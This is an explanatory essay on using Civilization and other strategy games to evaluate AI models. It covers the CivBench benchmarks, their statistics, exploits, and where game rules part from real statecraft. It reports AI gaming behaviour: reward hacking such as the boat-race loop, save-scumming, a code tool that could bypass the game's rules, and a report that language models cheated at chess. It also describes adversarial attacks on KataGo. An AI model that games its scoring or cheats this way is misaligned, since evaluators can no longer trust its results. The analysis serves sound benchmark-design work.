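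It isn't clear why the briefings helped some models and harmed Sonnet. They roughly halved the text each model had to read, which may help a model that loses track of details in long reports. They also removed information, including exact figures for how players regard one another and details about spies, and a model that had used these well would do worse without them. Chen and colleagues found that models that gave their briefers more instructions tended to benefit more, but Sonnet gave instructions often and still got worse. Sonnet played only 28 games with each version, so the size of its decline is less certain than the sizes of the other two changes.

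Leaving tactics to the built-in AI makes the ratings harder to interpret in another way. The model has to discover what its numerical settings do, and the researchers saw models make small changes and watch the effects before going further. This is a sensible way to learn unfamiliar controls, but a player who already understood them would spend that time on strategy. The built-in AI also supplies part of the military analysis the model receives, so it influences the model's view of the war as well as the fighting. Chen and colleagues accept that CivBench-V rates the whole combination of model, instructions and controls.

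Liu and colleagues measured the effect of software on a single model more directly. They had Qwen3-8B play Freeciv from 45 starting positions, eight times each, with several kinds of software. On its own, the model averaged 7.4 points and lost its entire civilization in 30% of games. With a version of *SAGA*'s divided planning, the same model averaged 13.2 points, nearly twice as many, and lost everything in 9% of games. This may understate what *SAGA* can do, because the game rejected 42% of the decisions their adaptation produced, and a version better fitted to Freeciv might have done better.

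### Tools and advice in Civilization VI

The tools in CivBench-VI began as a weekend project. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson describes finding a connection that the game's developers had left in for debugging. He used it to build the tools with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which also tested them by playing. Whenever Claude Code got stuck, they built another tool. Because the tools were designed around the problems Claude ran into, they may suit the way Claude plays better than the way other models play.

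Some of the tools also failed during play, as in the Portugal game. A model that orders the right response but gets an error message loses just as one that never notices the threat does, so researchers have to check the logs, which record failed calls, to tell bad strategy from broken software. To find out how much a fault mattered, they could repair the tool, reload the position and let the model try again.

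The software can also make a model look better than it is. Andrews and colleagues' harness suggests sites for new cities, estimates the damage from an attack and assesses which kinds of victory are still realistic. When a model gives up on a hopeless religious victory, it may have worked out for itself that it couldn't win that way, or it may have read this in the harness's assessment.

The playbook adds human strategic advice. It explains that a small empire at turn 100 rarely catches up, and that a player short of cities should usually train a settler. It recommends two cities by turn 40, three by turn 60 and four by turn 80, and sets targets for exploring the map. A model that expands on schedule shows it can follow this advice, which is useful, but not that it would have chosen the schedule itself.

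Andrews and colleagues introduced the playbook partly to make the tests more reliable. Before they had the full harness, only 4 of 19 development games reached a natural end. Those games used much more basic software throughout, so they can't show what the playbook contributed. A direct test would use the current tools to compare games from the same starting positions with and without the playbook's advice.

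### Three wins in 23 games

Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games in CivBench-VI, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, GPT-5.4 won none of eight and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. Andrews and colleagues calculated that a split at least this uneven would occur 53% of the time if all four models were equally likely to win (p = 0.530). The results therefore give no reason to think that Claude is a better player than the others.

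The overall win rate is also very uncertain. Three wins in 23 is 13%, but a player with a somewhat higher or lower true chance of winning could easily have produced the same result. If that chance is p and the games are independent, the probability of exactly k wins is:

P(k wins) = C(23, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(23 − k)

Here C(23, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games are the wins. An exact 95% confidence interval leaves out any value of p that would give less than a 2.5% chance of so few wins, or of so many. At the upper limit, p = 33.6%, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three wins are about 0.01%, 0.09%, 0.53% and 1.86%, which add up to about 2.5%. At the lower limit, p = 2.8%, three or more wins would happen 2.5% of the time.

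The true win rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 34%. An average competitor would win one in eight eight-player games and one in four four-player games. Both rates fall within that range, so the results can't show whether the models did better or worse than average.

This interval also combines games played under different conditions. Four of the 23 were played on a snowflake-shaped map where only a military victory counted, and the models lost all four. Claude and GPT-5.4 each played two of these games, and Gemini played none. All three wins were science victories on the main map. Counting only the 19 games played there raises the win rate to 16%, with an interval from about 3% to 40%.

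Which games are counted can also affect a win rate. Andrews and colleagues included only games that had complete logs and reached a natural end or the turn limit. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, games in which a player reloaded a save to escape a bad result are also excluded. This is necessary because the 76 tools include commands to save and reload. Leaving out unfinished games is reasonable when the software crashed, but it would inflate the win rate of a model that often got stuck through its own mistakes.

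Other measures separated the models only slightly better than wins did. Andrews and colleagues examined 13 of them, including final science output, gold and number of cities. On most, two games by the same model differed about as much as two games by different models. The clearest exception was the share of the map explored by turn 100. If the 13 measures were independent, at least one would stand out this much by luck about 8% of the time. The playbook also includes advice to explore half the map by turn 100, so the difference may reflect how closely each model followed it.

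Comparing final scores doesn't solve the problem either, because Andrews and colleagues divide each model's score by the winner's, so the result depends on the opponents. Claude could score lower in a game that lasted until turn 326 against a strong Korea than GPT would in a game that ended at turn 230 against weaker rivals, even if Claude had built the larger empire.

### The price of a reliable result

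More games would reduce the role of luck, but they are slow and expensive. Each game in CivBench-VI costs between $31 and $229 in model fees and takes two to eight hours. Suppose one model's true win rate is 25% and another's is 12.5%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 150 games from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 300 games would cost between $9,300 and $68,700. The game accepts only one connection at a time, so a single computer would have to run nonstop for 25 to 100 days.

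CivBench-V needs fewer games because its estimator uses information from every turn. Chen and colleagues tested how many games a stable rating requires by adding a setup's games one at a time and recalculating its rating. The rating for Sonnet 4.5 without briefings settled within 20 games. The rating for Kimi K2.5 without briefings was unstable for about 40 games and settled after 50 to 60. Hundreds of turns from one game are still much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate games, because a good starting position or an early lucky war can affect the rest of the game.

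The CivBench-V study cost an estimated $10,497 in model fees, before any discounts. Each game cost about $52 for Sonnet 4.5 without briefings, $8 for Kimi K2.5 and 65 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, so sixty games would cost roughly $3,100 for Sonnet and $39 for GPT-OSS-120B. Sonnet was the most expensive model and played the fewest games, and Chen and colleagues warn that its ratings may not have settled. Any test of the strongest models, which governments would most like to know about, is likely to have the same problem because those models are often the most expensive.

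Researchers can also compare models more reliably, without running more games, by giving every model the same starting positions. In Liu and colleagues' Freeciv tests, each player played the same 45 positions eight times, so none could gain an advantage from better starting land. Luck still affects the rest of each game, but researchers can estimate how much by comparing repeated games from the same position.

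### Strategy guides in the training data

A model that makes a good move in Civilization may have worked it out or learned it from a guide. Andrews and colleagues describe Civilization VI as having "a decade of guides, forums" for models to learn from, whereas little has been written about Freeciv. They see some benefit in these guides, because when a model probably knows the right strategy but fails to carry it out, the problem is in execution. But the guides also make success harder to interpret. *GameBench* (2024) instead tested models on nine games for which strategy explanations were unlikely to make up much of the training data.

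Liu and colleagues repeated their test of judging positions in Othello and got an odd result that memorised advice may explain. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 81% of the traps but only 49% of the ordinary pairs, so it often preferred the player with fewer discs even when the leader finished ahead. Othello guides commonly teach beginners not to collect too many discs early. Sol may have applied that lesson too broadly, although its answers alone can't prove where the habit came from. In Freeciv, which has fewer guides, Sol chose the lower-scoring position in only 33% of the traps.

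Changing the rules would give better evidence. For example, researchers could make settlers require much more production, so that the usual advice to expand quickly became wrong, and explain the change to the model before the game. A model that worked out the consequences would expand more slowly, while one that relied on remembered guides would probably keep founding cities too fast. Researchers would also need to change the playbook, because its targets for the number of cities match the usual advice.

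## When is a win an exploit rather than good strategy?

A win is an exploit if it depends on a quirk of the rules, the opponent or the software that has no counterpart in the situation the game depicts. A model might beat Civilization's built-in AI by planning better, or because that AI will sell it almost anything. Both count as wins, but only the first is much evidence of strategic competence.

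### Gaps in the rules

Soren Johnson, the lead designer of Civilization IV, recalls in Game Developer's *GD Column 17* (2011) that the Civilization team had a saying, "water finds a crack", meaning that players would find any hole in the rules and use it repeatedly. In Civilization III, chopping down a forest gave the nearest city 10 units of production. Players could later replant the forest, so the best use of a worker was to plant and chop the same land forever.

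A more serious gap in the rules favoured huge numbers of tiny cities. Each citizen worked one tile of land, and every city also worked the tile it stood on without needing a citizen. A hundred citizens therefore worked 150 tiles in fifty cities of two, but only 105 in five cities of twenty. Johnson writes that this strategy made the hardest difficulty levels trivially easy. Civilization IV ended it by charging maintenance for each city, at a rate that rose with the number of cities.

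No real country could put 43% more land to use just by splitting its cities into small towns, so a model that won this way would have found an exploit. Early expansion in general is not an exploit, because settling new land can bring a real state more resources too.

Paradox games have had similar gaps. In Europa Universalis IV, a trade policy could create a centre that converted the surrounding region to the player's religion. The centre stayed when the player ended the policy, so players could create several. Paradox changed the rules so that ending the policy removes the centre.

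Designers and evaluators worry about such tricks for different reasons. Johnson objects mainly to those that crowd out every other way to play or make the game a chore, and he defends some others as fun. An evaluator has to ask whether a trick resembles anything outside the game, because even a fun, well-balanced trick can be worthless as evidence of strategic competence.

### Opponents that never learn

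Some exploits work only because of the built-in AI. The fan forum CivFanatics runs a monthly competition in which players start Civilization VI from the same position and describe their games. In *6otM161 AAR*, a player leading Mali reports trying for a culture victory by buying Great Works, the paintings, books and music that attract tourists. The other civilizations sold the player every Great Work they produced until turn 201, when they stopped selling, and the game ended on turn 210. Human rivals would probably have stopped much earlier, once they saw what the purchases were for.

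The weakness can be a simple arithmetic flaw. In Stellaris, a Paradox game about space empires, the built-in AI scores each proposed trade and accepts if the total is high enough. A player explains in *Eminent Diplomats tradition allows to exploit the AI for free ressources* that one bonus added a flat five points to every offer. If the player asked for a gift that the AI scored at −4, the total came to +1, and the AI agreed. The player could repeat this every month with nearly every computer-run empire. Another player replied that most multiplayer groups already banned trading resources with the AI, because there were other ways to get them for free.

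Designers leave some weaknesses in the built-in AI on purpose. In *Designer Notes… Live at GDC! (with Frank Lantz)*, Johnson explains that good players found new cities as fast as they can, and that the AI rarely punishes them for it. Early attacks are hard to program and players dislike suffering them, so designers have avoided them. People who play against one another still expand quickly, but they know that leaving a new city undefended could lose them the game.

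This matters for CivBench-VI, where the playbook recommends rapid expansion and all the opponents are built-in AIs. The advice would probably still be sound against people, but a model that left its new cities unguarded could avoid losing them far more often than it would against people.

Taking advantage of an opponent's weakness is also an ordinary part of strategy. A general who notices that the enemy always sends its reserves to the same place should use that knowledge. A win is an exploit when it depends on a weakness that a real opponent wouldn't have, or would correct after losing to it once or twice. Real governments do sometimes sell valuable things too cheaply, but few would do so for 200 turns to a rival who was about to win as a result.

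### Reloading a saved game

A player who can reload can try a risky move until it works. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success. With up to five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

When a player can take back a failed invasion and try again, which no government can do, a bad gamble becomes fairly safe even though the player's judgement is no better.

In Civilization III, Johnson's team tried to stop players from reloading lost battles in the hope of better luck by storing the random seed in the save file, so that a reloaded battle always ended the same way. Some players complained that the game was cheating, and the team made the feature optional. Even with the feature on, a player who reloads after a defeat knows that the attack will fail and can do something else.

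In CivBench-VI, the model itself can load saved games. Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, lists four commands in the harness that do this. They have a legitimate use, since Civilization VI can freeze while the other players take their turns, and one of the commands closes the game, restarts it and loads a save. Without these commands, crashes would end many games.

The developers instead exclude games with what the dataset's Hugging Face page calls "save scumming", players' term for reloading repeatedly to get a better result. Andrews and colleagues don't mention reloading in their paper's conditions for including a game. Neither source specifies how many reloads would disqualify a game.

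The number of reloads would be a poor basis for excluding games. A model that reloads six times because the game keeps freezing gains little, while one that reloads once after losing its capital may save its whole game. The logs record what happened just before each reload, so an evaluator could exclude games in which the model reloaded to change a bad result.

### Code inside the game

The harness also includes a tool that runs any code the model writes inside the game. The tool is described to the model as an "advanced escape hatch," with an instruction to prefer the ordinary tools. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, the model playing Portugal launched a nuclear strike on Toulouse but still lost. It used a code tool to work out how the game's launch commands fired.

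Using code to launch the nuclear weapon may have been fair play, even though it looks like tampering. A human player who owns a nuclear weapon can launch it by clicking on a target, but Glama's list of unit orders, which includes moving, attacking and founding a city, has no nuclear strike. If the model obtained its weapons by the normal rules and the game still checked that the launch was legal, the code only gave it an option that any human player would have had. If it had used code to create a weapon or add gold to its treasury, the result would have been worthless as evidence of good strategy.

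Glama's *civ6-mcp*, the project's description of itself, promises "No cheats" because the model acts through the game's own rule-enforcing commands. That claim seems reasonable for the ordinary tools, but it is harder to guarantee for a tool that accepts arbitrary code, which might also reveal information hidden from a human player, such as the contents of unexplored land. Civilization VI itself treats these games differently from ordinary ones, disabling achievements (awards for players' feats) when the debugging connection that the harness needs is switched on.

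An evaluator could settle most cases by asking whether a person could have seen the same information or given the same order through the normal screen. They can ask this about each use of the code tool in the logs. Even fair use of the tool mostly shows programming skill. Working out an undocumented command is impressive, but it does little to help an evaluator judge strategic decisions such as bombing Toulouse.

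### A longer history of loopholes

Programs trained to maximise a score have long found loopholes. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets along the course earned points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

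Even a program that learns nothing can exploit a game's rules. In Europa Universalis IV, players can set their subject states' armies to be passive. Paradox's *Europa Universalis IV Development Diary 19th of July 2022* (2022) explains that passive armies used to stand still and suffer attrition, the steady loss of soldiers to hunger and disease. The developers reordered the armies' priorities to prevent this. But armies take no attrition while fighting, so some passive armies began marching into foreign territory to look for battles.

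One remedy is to tie the reward more closely to the result that matters. Liu and colleagues rewarded a Freeciv player using a trained judge that was meant to avoid scoreboard traps. They kept the real final score as part of the reward, so the player couldn't gain much from positions that merely looked good to the judge. As the player improved, they also updated the judge's comparison positions, but only if the judge's estimates still ranked recent games roughly correctly. These measures guard against flaws in the judge but not in Freeciv's rules, because a player that found a quirk that raised its final score would still earn the reward.

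Go provides the clearest example of a strong player with a hidden weakness. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and by 2023 they had reported a win rate above 97% against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The attacking program played Go poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo with it himself.

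KataGo beats the best humans, ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. An Elo rating, like those in CivBench-V, can't represent this circle because it ranks all players on a single scale. A model's rating against the built-in AI could be accurate and still be a poor predictor of how the model would do against someone who had studied it for weaknesses.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs could resist the old attacks, but none could withstand an attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. Training on known examples had not removed the underlying weakness, even though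 Go has simple rules and KataGo had played millions of games.

Language models have also broken rules outright. In 2025, researchers reported that some cheated at chess when facing a stronger opponent.

### Mali's unexpected win

A surprising win isn't necessarily an exploit, because finding a route that others have missed is a large part of strategy. In one of Wilkinson's games, the model led Mali, bought what it couldn't build, and won on turn 271 even though it was last on score.

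The rules encourage playing Mali this way. Its cities get 30% less production towards buildings and units than other civilizations' cities, but its mines earn extra gold and its special market district makes purchases cheaper. *Mansa Musa*, the entry on one of Mali's leaders in the game's encyclopedia, the Civilopedia, mentions "a large gold focus". The designers gave Mali both the production penalty and the gold advantages on purpose, and the model used the advantages to make up for the penalty.

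The idea was not new, either. Several human players have won science victories as Mali, and one reports in *6otM178 AAR* that they used faith, the game's religious currency, to buy campuses and libraries. The model may have learned the approach from accounts like this. Recognising when a known idea fits the position is still a useful skill, but it is different from inventing an idea.

That player won on turn 275, and another player in the same competition won on turn 168. *6otM178 Announcement* lists the game's pace as standard. The model won on turn 271, but CivBench-VI uses a quick setting on which everything takes about a third less to complete, so the model's win is closer to turn 400 at standard pace. The maps and opponents were different, so the comparison is only rough, but the model seems to have won slowly by the standards of experienced players.

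Optimal play can also be mistaken for cheating. In Civilization III, the computer-run civilizations traded technologies among themselves at such low prices that human players suspected a cartel. In PC Gamer's *Soren Johnson says Civ 3's bargaining table was a 'big mistake'*, Johnson says each was "simply pursuing the optimal strategy". The behaviour annoyed players, but it has a real counterpart, since countries that share knowledge can outpace one that doesn't.

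Mali's win therefore wasn't a trick with the software, and buying abroad or from private firms what the state can't make itself is a normal policy. But the instant delivery is artificial. A Civilization VI player with enough gold can have a finished university or a new army the same turn, while a real government with plenty of money may still wait years for a power station. We can't tell from the score or the victory screen how much of Mali's success depended on instant delivery, or on rivals that failed to notice that a civilization in last place was about to win.

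### Changing the game to find out

The best way to tell an exploit from good strategy is to change the suspicious part of the game and see whether the advantage survives. Depending on what is suspect, researchers can remove or alter a rule that has no real-world counterpart, replace the built-in AI with different opponents, preferably including people, or take away the reload commands or the code tool. Unfamiliar rules, such as costlier settlers, can also help separate reasoning from remembered advice.

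Designers have already done some of these experiments by accident. Civilization IV's maintenance costs ended the advantage of tiny cities. Fast expansion keeps most of its advantage when the opponents are people instead of the built-in AI, but leaving new cities undefended becomes much riskier. Epoch AI made a similar change on purpose when it banned the card that had let GPT-6 Astra avoid much of the difficulty of Earthborne Rangers.

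A change can make the game harder for everyone, so a fall in one model's win rate isn't enough to show that it relied on an exploit. Researchers need a second player for comparison. If A and B are two models' win rates in the normal game, and A′ and B′ are their win rates in the altered one, then:

share of the lead that survives = (A′ − B′) / (A − B)

The following numbers are invented. Model A buys most of its buildings and pays for them through trade deals with the built-in AI, while Model B builds almost everything itself. Each model plays 200 games under each set of conditions, from the same starting positions.

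| Conditions (invented results) | Model A wins | Model B wins | A's lead | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 40% | 25% | 15 points | – |
| Purchases take ten turns to arrive | 33% | 20% | 13 points | 87% |
| New technologies with unfamiliar effects | 30% | 19% | 11 points | 73% |
| Rivals that bargain harder | 22% | 21% | 1 point | 7% |

Instant delivery helped both models, but A's lead over B hardly depended on it. Most of the lead also remained under unfamiliar rules, so A wasn't just repeating what it had read about the usual ones. The lead almost disappeared when the rivals stopped making generous deals. A was therefore probably better than B mainly at getting money out of the built-in AI, which is weak evidence that it would negotiate well with people.

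Even with 200 games in each cell, the drop in A's lead from 15 points to 1 has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the lead probably did shrink, but by an uncertain amount. The whole experiment would take 1,600 games, which would cost between about $50,000 and $366,000 at CivBench-VI's prices. Starting from saved positions shortly before the suspicious move would be cheaper, but it would miss any effects that take a hundred turns to appear.

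Both models also need a realistic chance of winning the altered game. If the new rivals were so strong that A and B each won 2% of their games, A's lead would disappear whether or not it had relied on an exploit.

The result also depends on whether the models know about the change. If researchers tell A in advance that rivals will bargain harder, a good strategist would look for another source of income. If A finds one and keeps its lead, its old method was an exploit, but it does have the ability to find methods that work. If A keeps offering the same deals for 200 turns, it has also failed to revise its plan, which is a worse problem than relying on a single loophole. Researchers can use the logs to distinguish these cases, and a failure to revise would be useful to know about even if A still had the higher win rate.

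When a game's rules change, the most common result is probably that part of an advantage survives. For example, when the Freeciv rules changed, Liu and colleagues' judge kept about a third of its advantage over guessing on traps, although none of that advantage came from an exploit.

Passing these tests can't prove that no exploit remains. Researchers can alter only the rules and opponents they think of, and the Go programs kept losing to attacks that their defenders had not anticipated. A stronger test would be to pay skilled players to study a model's past games and look for ways to beat it. If the model kept most of its advantage against them, that would be much better evidence of good strategy than wins against the built-in AI alone.

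## How do the rules of these games differ from real statecraft?

A model could win Civilization without any exploit and still owe the win to rules that no government lives under. The rules define what counts as winning, the reports are accurate, and soldiers go where the player sends them. Each of these conveniences removes a skill from the test:

| In the game | In government | Skill that goes untested |
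|---|---|---|
| The rules fix what counts as winning | People disagree about what the country should aim for | Choosing between aims and defending the choice |
| Figures are exact and true | Intelligence is partial, late and sometimes planted | Judging how far to trust a source |
| The player picks from a list of legal actions | Officials can propose something nobody has tried | Inventing an option and judging it without precedent |
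| One mind gives every order | Ministries, parliaments and publics can refuse or delay | Winning consent and getting a decision carried out |
| Everyone knows the last possible turn | Relations continue with no agreed end | Protecting a reputation |
| A player who loses can start again | Deaths and lost territory are permanent | Deciding how much risk to take with other people's lives |

### Designed to be fun

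Sid Meier, who created Civilization, says in CivFanatics' *Eurogamer article interview with Sid Meier*, "If there's anything in reality that's not fun, we will change it." He adds that a designer can always find a historical precedent afterwards. Shafer, the lead designer of Civilization V, says in Game Developer's *Civ V's Shafer* (2010) that historical accuracy is "not really a goal". His team used history as a framework and as a source of people players enjoy recognising, such as George Washington.

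Other studios do more research. *Video Games as Participatory Public History* (McCall, 2018) contrasts Meier, who relied on well-known ideas and a little reading, with Paradox, which takes pride in studying each period. But McCall notes that all these companies mainly want to make a successful game, and that players like having interesting choices.

That requirement affects what a game can show about policy. Soren Johnson, the designer of Civilization IV, gives the example of Prison Architect in a 2023 talk published as Designer Notes' *You Have No Idea How Hard It Is To Run A Sweatshop*. Players run a prison and can favour either punishment or rehabilitation. Both approaches have to work, whatever the designers believe, or there would be only one way to play. Civilization's routes to victory need a similar balance. If a model wins through science more often than through conquest, that may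 reflect how the designers balanced the two, and it isn't evidence about which would serve a real country better.

Some rules reflect the limits of the hardware rather than the designer's opinions. Will Wright, who made SimCity, admired the urban thinker Jane Jacobs, who wanted homes, shops and workplaces mixed together. But the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, couldn't handle simulating the pedestrians in such a city. SimCity therefore had separate residential, commercial and industrial zones, which Jacobs opposed.

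### The theory of the state in Europa Universalis

Paradox's games contain a more deliberate theory. Devereaux explains in *Teaching Paradox, Europa Universalis IV, Part II* (2021) that Europa Universalis IV closely follows neorealism, a school of thought about international relations. According to neorealism, leaders want their state to survive because they usually lose power, and often their lives, when it doesn't. The main threat to survival is a foreign army, so they want military strength, which requires money and soldiers. In a farming economy, both come from land. States therefore try to take land, and each one that succeeds makes its neighbours less safe, so they do the same.

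In the game, improving a province by one point of development takes about 40 resource points, while absorbing one point's worth of conquered land takes about 10. Devereaux defends the difference, citing the historian Azar Gat's argument that before the industrial revolution conquest brought far greater returns than investment. If anything, he thinks the game makes conquest require too many resources.

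Suppose a player chooses Burgundy in 1444. France is stronger and will soon absorb the smaller French states around it. If Burgundy waits, it will survive only as long as France allows. The player therefore attacks Lorraine, which lies between Burgundy's two separate territories, while France is busy fighting England. Even a player with no desire for conquest may conclude that attacking is the safest course.

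Devereaux thinks this is an excellent way for students to feel pressures that he could otherwise only describe. But he faults the theory for tending to assume that leaders are rational and for often underrating the customs, culture and shared norms that restrain them. The computer-run states join forces against a dominant power less effectively than real states did, so one country can take over a region more easily than it should.

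The theory also fits some centuries better than others. Victoria II, another Paradox game, covers 1836 to the early twentieth century, when industry had made armies much larger and wars much more destructive. In one of Devereaux's games, computer-run France could raise 450,000 soldiers at the start and 2.24 million by 1921, although the population of its core territory had only about doubled. The game pushes the great powers towards a world war. Yet Devereaux (2021) writes in *Teaching Paradox, Victoria II, Part II* that staying out is often best for a player's score, and that even winning is generally worse than not fighting.

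A model might learn to conquer its neighbours in Europa Universalis IV and to stay out of the great war in Victoria II. That would show a real ability to work out what each game's rules reward. But someone who saw only one of the results might call the model a warmonger or a peacemaker, when it had just followed that game's incentives.

Europa Universalis IV also exaggerates what states can do. A player can press a button to replace a province's culture with that of the ruling state, which usually takes three to ten years. ACOUP's *Teaching Paradox, Europa Universalis IV, Part I* compares this with real history, in which peaceful assimilation takes generations and attempts to force it quickly have involved genocide and ethnic cleansing. In the game, conversion doesn't reduce the province's development or raise unrest, so a player who wants an orderly province has a strong incentive to use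 it.

The same essay criticises the game for treating states as almost the only actors in history. Some peoples who had no state appear as if they had one, while others are passive "uncolonized land" for states to settle. Civilization has a related problem with borders. In PC Gamer's *Civilization 7 senior historian prays it'll be a 'gateway drug' into textbooks*, Andrew Johnson, a historian at the studio that makes the game, says that in parts of Southeast Asia a person could belong to the Cambodian, Thai and Laotian states at once, and pay tribute to all of them or none. Civilization leaves this out because its map needs clear borders. Diplomats sometimes avoid a war by leaving it vague who rules a place, but players can't practise this in the game because every tile has one owner or none.

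### Whose idea of winning?

Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 9, 2022* (2022) that explicit conditions for winning and losing are the strongest way rules influence players. A score can have a similar effect even when the game has no victory condition. Europa Universalis IV scores a state on its administrative, military and diplomatic power, and gives no points for its people's quality of life, so a player who keeps a small country peaceful and well fed will rank low.

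McCall describes the result as "a clarity of purpose rare for historical agents". A Civilization player must choose which kind of victory to pursue, but the aim is always to win. The model playing Portugal had to work out whether it could win by diplomacy, but not whether winning was worth two nuclear strikes or what the people of Portugal would have preferred.

A government has no agreed score to maximise. One minister wants shorter hospital waiting lists, another wants a larger navy and a third wants lower taxes. All three can be right about the facts and still disagree because they value different things, so more calculation won't settle the disagreement.

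This gap matters less for some uses of AI than for others. If a minister asks an adviser for the cheapest way to halve the country's gas imports by 2035, the adviser has a fixed aim, much as a player does. But a good adviser would also notice if the plan made heating unaffordable for poorer households and would ask whether the minister still wanted it, whereas a Civilization player has nobody to ask.

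### Reports that are never wrong

CivBench-VI withholds a great deal of information until the model requests it, but the answers are very precise. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, the software gives Babylon's military strength as 245 and the model's as 156, calculates the ratio of 1.6 and warns that Babylon is much stronger. It also itemises France's attitude, with five points for receiving a delegation and minus three for having a different kind of government. Unseen parts of the map are labelled, so the model can tell an empty tile from one it hasn't seen.

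Europa Universalis IV gives players even more information. Its ledger updates every day of game time and shows exactly how many men each country has available for conscription. Devereaux notes on ACOUP that early modern states didn't know this about themselves, let alone their rivals, and that even modern states can often only estimate such things.

The games therefore test how a player copes with missing information, but barely test how it copes with false information. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour is planning an attack. Satellite photographs then show troops moving to the border. Analysts would expect to see this in 80% of cases if an attack was coming, and in 30% if it wasn't, because armies also hold exercises. The chance of an attack is now:

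(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 53%

But the neighbour may know about the satellites and move troops just to frighten the government into concessions. If that possibility raises the 30% to 60%, the chance of attack given the same photographs is only 36%. All these numbers are guesses, and experts will disagree about them. A model playing Civilization can misread the figure of 245, but it doesn't have to consider who supplied the figure or why.

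Diplomacy is a partial exception. Its players have to judge whether six other people mean what they write, which is good practice in doubting promises. But they see the whole board, so they get no practice in doubting reports about where the armies are.

### Choosing from a list

The harness in CivBench-VI lists the enemies each unit can attack or the improvements it can build, and what each city can produce. This keeps the model from wasting turns on impossible orders, but it also means the model never has to come up with options itself.

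In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and called it a "quarantine", partly because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The name helped him stop ships without declaring that a war had begun. Civilization could easily include a blockade, but renaming it would not affect any other player.

Games also offer choices that no ruler had. McCall gives the example of Imperium Romanum, in which the player places every building in a Roman city. Real cities grew through far more complicated processes, and a governor who wanted to move the market would have had to deal with the people already using it.

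Adding more actions would not solve the problem, because designers don't know what would happen if someone tried something new. Soren Johnson illustrates this with baseball in Designer Notes. Teams normally rotate five starting pitchers, so that each gets four days' rest. In 2015, the analyst Bill James argued for using three and having each throw fewer pitches per game. A computer simulation can't settle the question, he argues, because designers adjust its numbers until they match real seasons, and no team had played a season that way. The simulated team's success would only reflect the designers' guesses about how fatigue affects pitchers.

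A new kind of economic sanction lacks the fixed rules and more than a century of detailed records that baseball has, so a game that included one would be even less able to show whether it works. Full-press Diplomacy gives players more room for invention, since they can propose any bargain they can describe, but the orders they write are still limited to holding, moving, supporting and carrying armies.

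### Orders that everyone obeys

In Europa Universalis IV, the player controls the state itself, and a change of king has little effect. Devereaux has gone decades of game time without noticing that a new family had taken the throne. He explains that when people say France "wants" something, they mean that various powerful people in France want it. In the game, the shorthand is literally true because a single decision-maker controls France.

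Europa Universalis V is more realistic about this. ACOUP's *Europa Universalis V Confirmed! (First Impressions)* describes how nobles, clergy and townspeople put up their own buildings, some of which do almost nothing except increase their political power. As in Devereaux's Holland game, taking away a group's privileges reduces stability, and the reduction is larger for more powerful groups. Because the harm from reform is immediate and the benefits come slowly, a country can get stuck with arrangements that everyone knows are holding it back. The government's control also weakens as travel distance from the capital increases, so remote areas belong to the state but pay it very little.

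Even so, the player loses some stability and the privilege is gone. A real ministry can agree to a reform and then spend three years writing the guidance. It can leak the plan to a newspaper, or follow the reform's wording while defeating its purpose. Parliament can vote the reform down, and voters can elect someone who promises to reverse it. Leaders spend much of their time persuading these people, which Civilization players never have to do with their own units.

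CivBench-V comes slightly closer to real statecraft, because the built-in AI may carry out the model's strategy in unexpected ways. But unlike a reluctant finance minister, the built-in AI has no career to protect and no views of its own, so the model has to learn how it responds but doesn't have to win it over.

Having a single decision-maker also makes the game harder in one respect, because nobody else can catch its mistakes. The model playing Korea thought it led the world in science when it was last. A real government has a statistics office, embassies and an opposition party, any of which might have pointed out the error. A model that forgets to watch its rivals when it plays alone might do well in an organisation that gives that job to someone else.

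### The last turn and the next game

CivBench-VI games end by turn 330, and the model sees the turn number in every overview. A known ending changes the value of keeping a promise. Suppose two states cooperate and each gains 3 points a round. If one betrays the other, it gains 5 points in that round, but the partner never trusts it again and it gets 1 point in every later round. If d is the chance that there will be another round, then:

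value of cooperating = 3 / (1 − d)

value of betraying = 5 + d / (1 − d)

When d is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and betraying is worth 14. The two are equal when d is 0.5. In the last round d is zero, so betraying earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. Players who expect this may stop trusting each other before the last round. The effect is stronger in Diplomacy, where only one player can win outright, so every alliance between players trying to do so has to end.

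Real leaders also face elections and retirement, and some take risks near the end of a term that they would have avoided earlier. But their country will have the same neighbours the following year, and officials on both sides will remember what happened. A model that attacks an ally on turn 325, near the end of a game, may be playing correctly, but the attack shows little about how it would treat a partner whose help it would need for another thirty years.

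Losing a game also hurts nobody and has few other consequences. Beginners who choose Burgundy may have to start over several times before they learn to deal with France, and Devereaux describes this as part of the learning curve. However, Andrews and colleagues list founding a city, placing a district (a specialised part of a city) and choosing a government as commitments that a player can't simply undo within a single game of Civilization. The game therefore does test whether a player thinks before making a commitment.

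People change their behaviour once they learn to see past a game's story. Johnson's talk describes an experiment with Incan Gold, a game in which players explore a temple and decide when to leave with their treasure before they lose it. Researchers made one version about firefighters rescuing people and another only about points. At first, players took more risks as firefighters, to save more people. By the fourth game, behaviour was much the same across all three versions.

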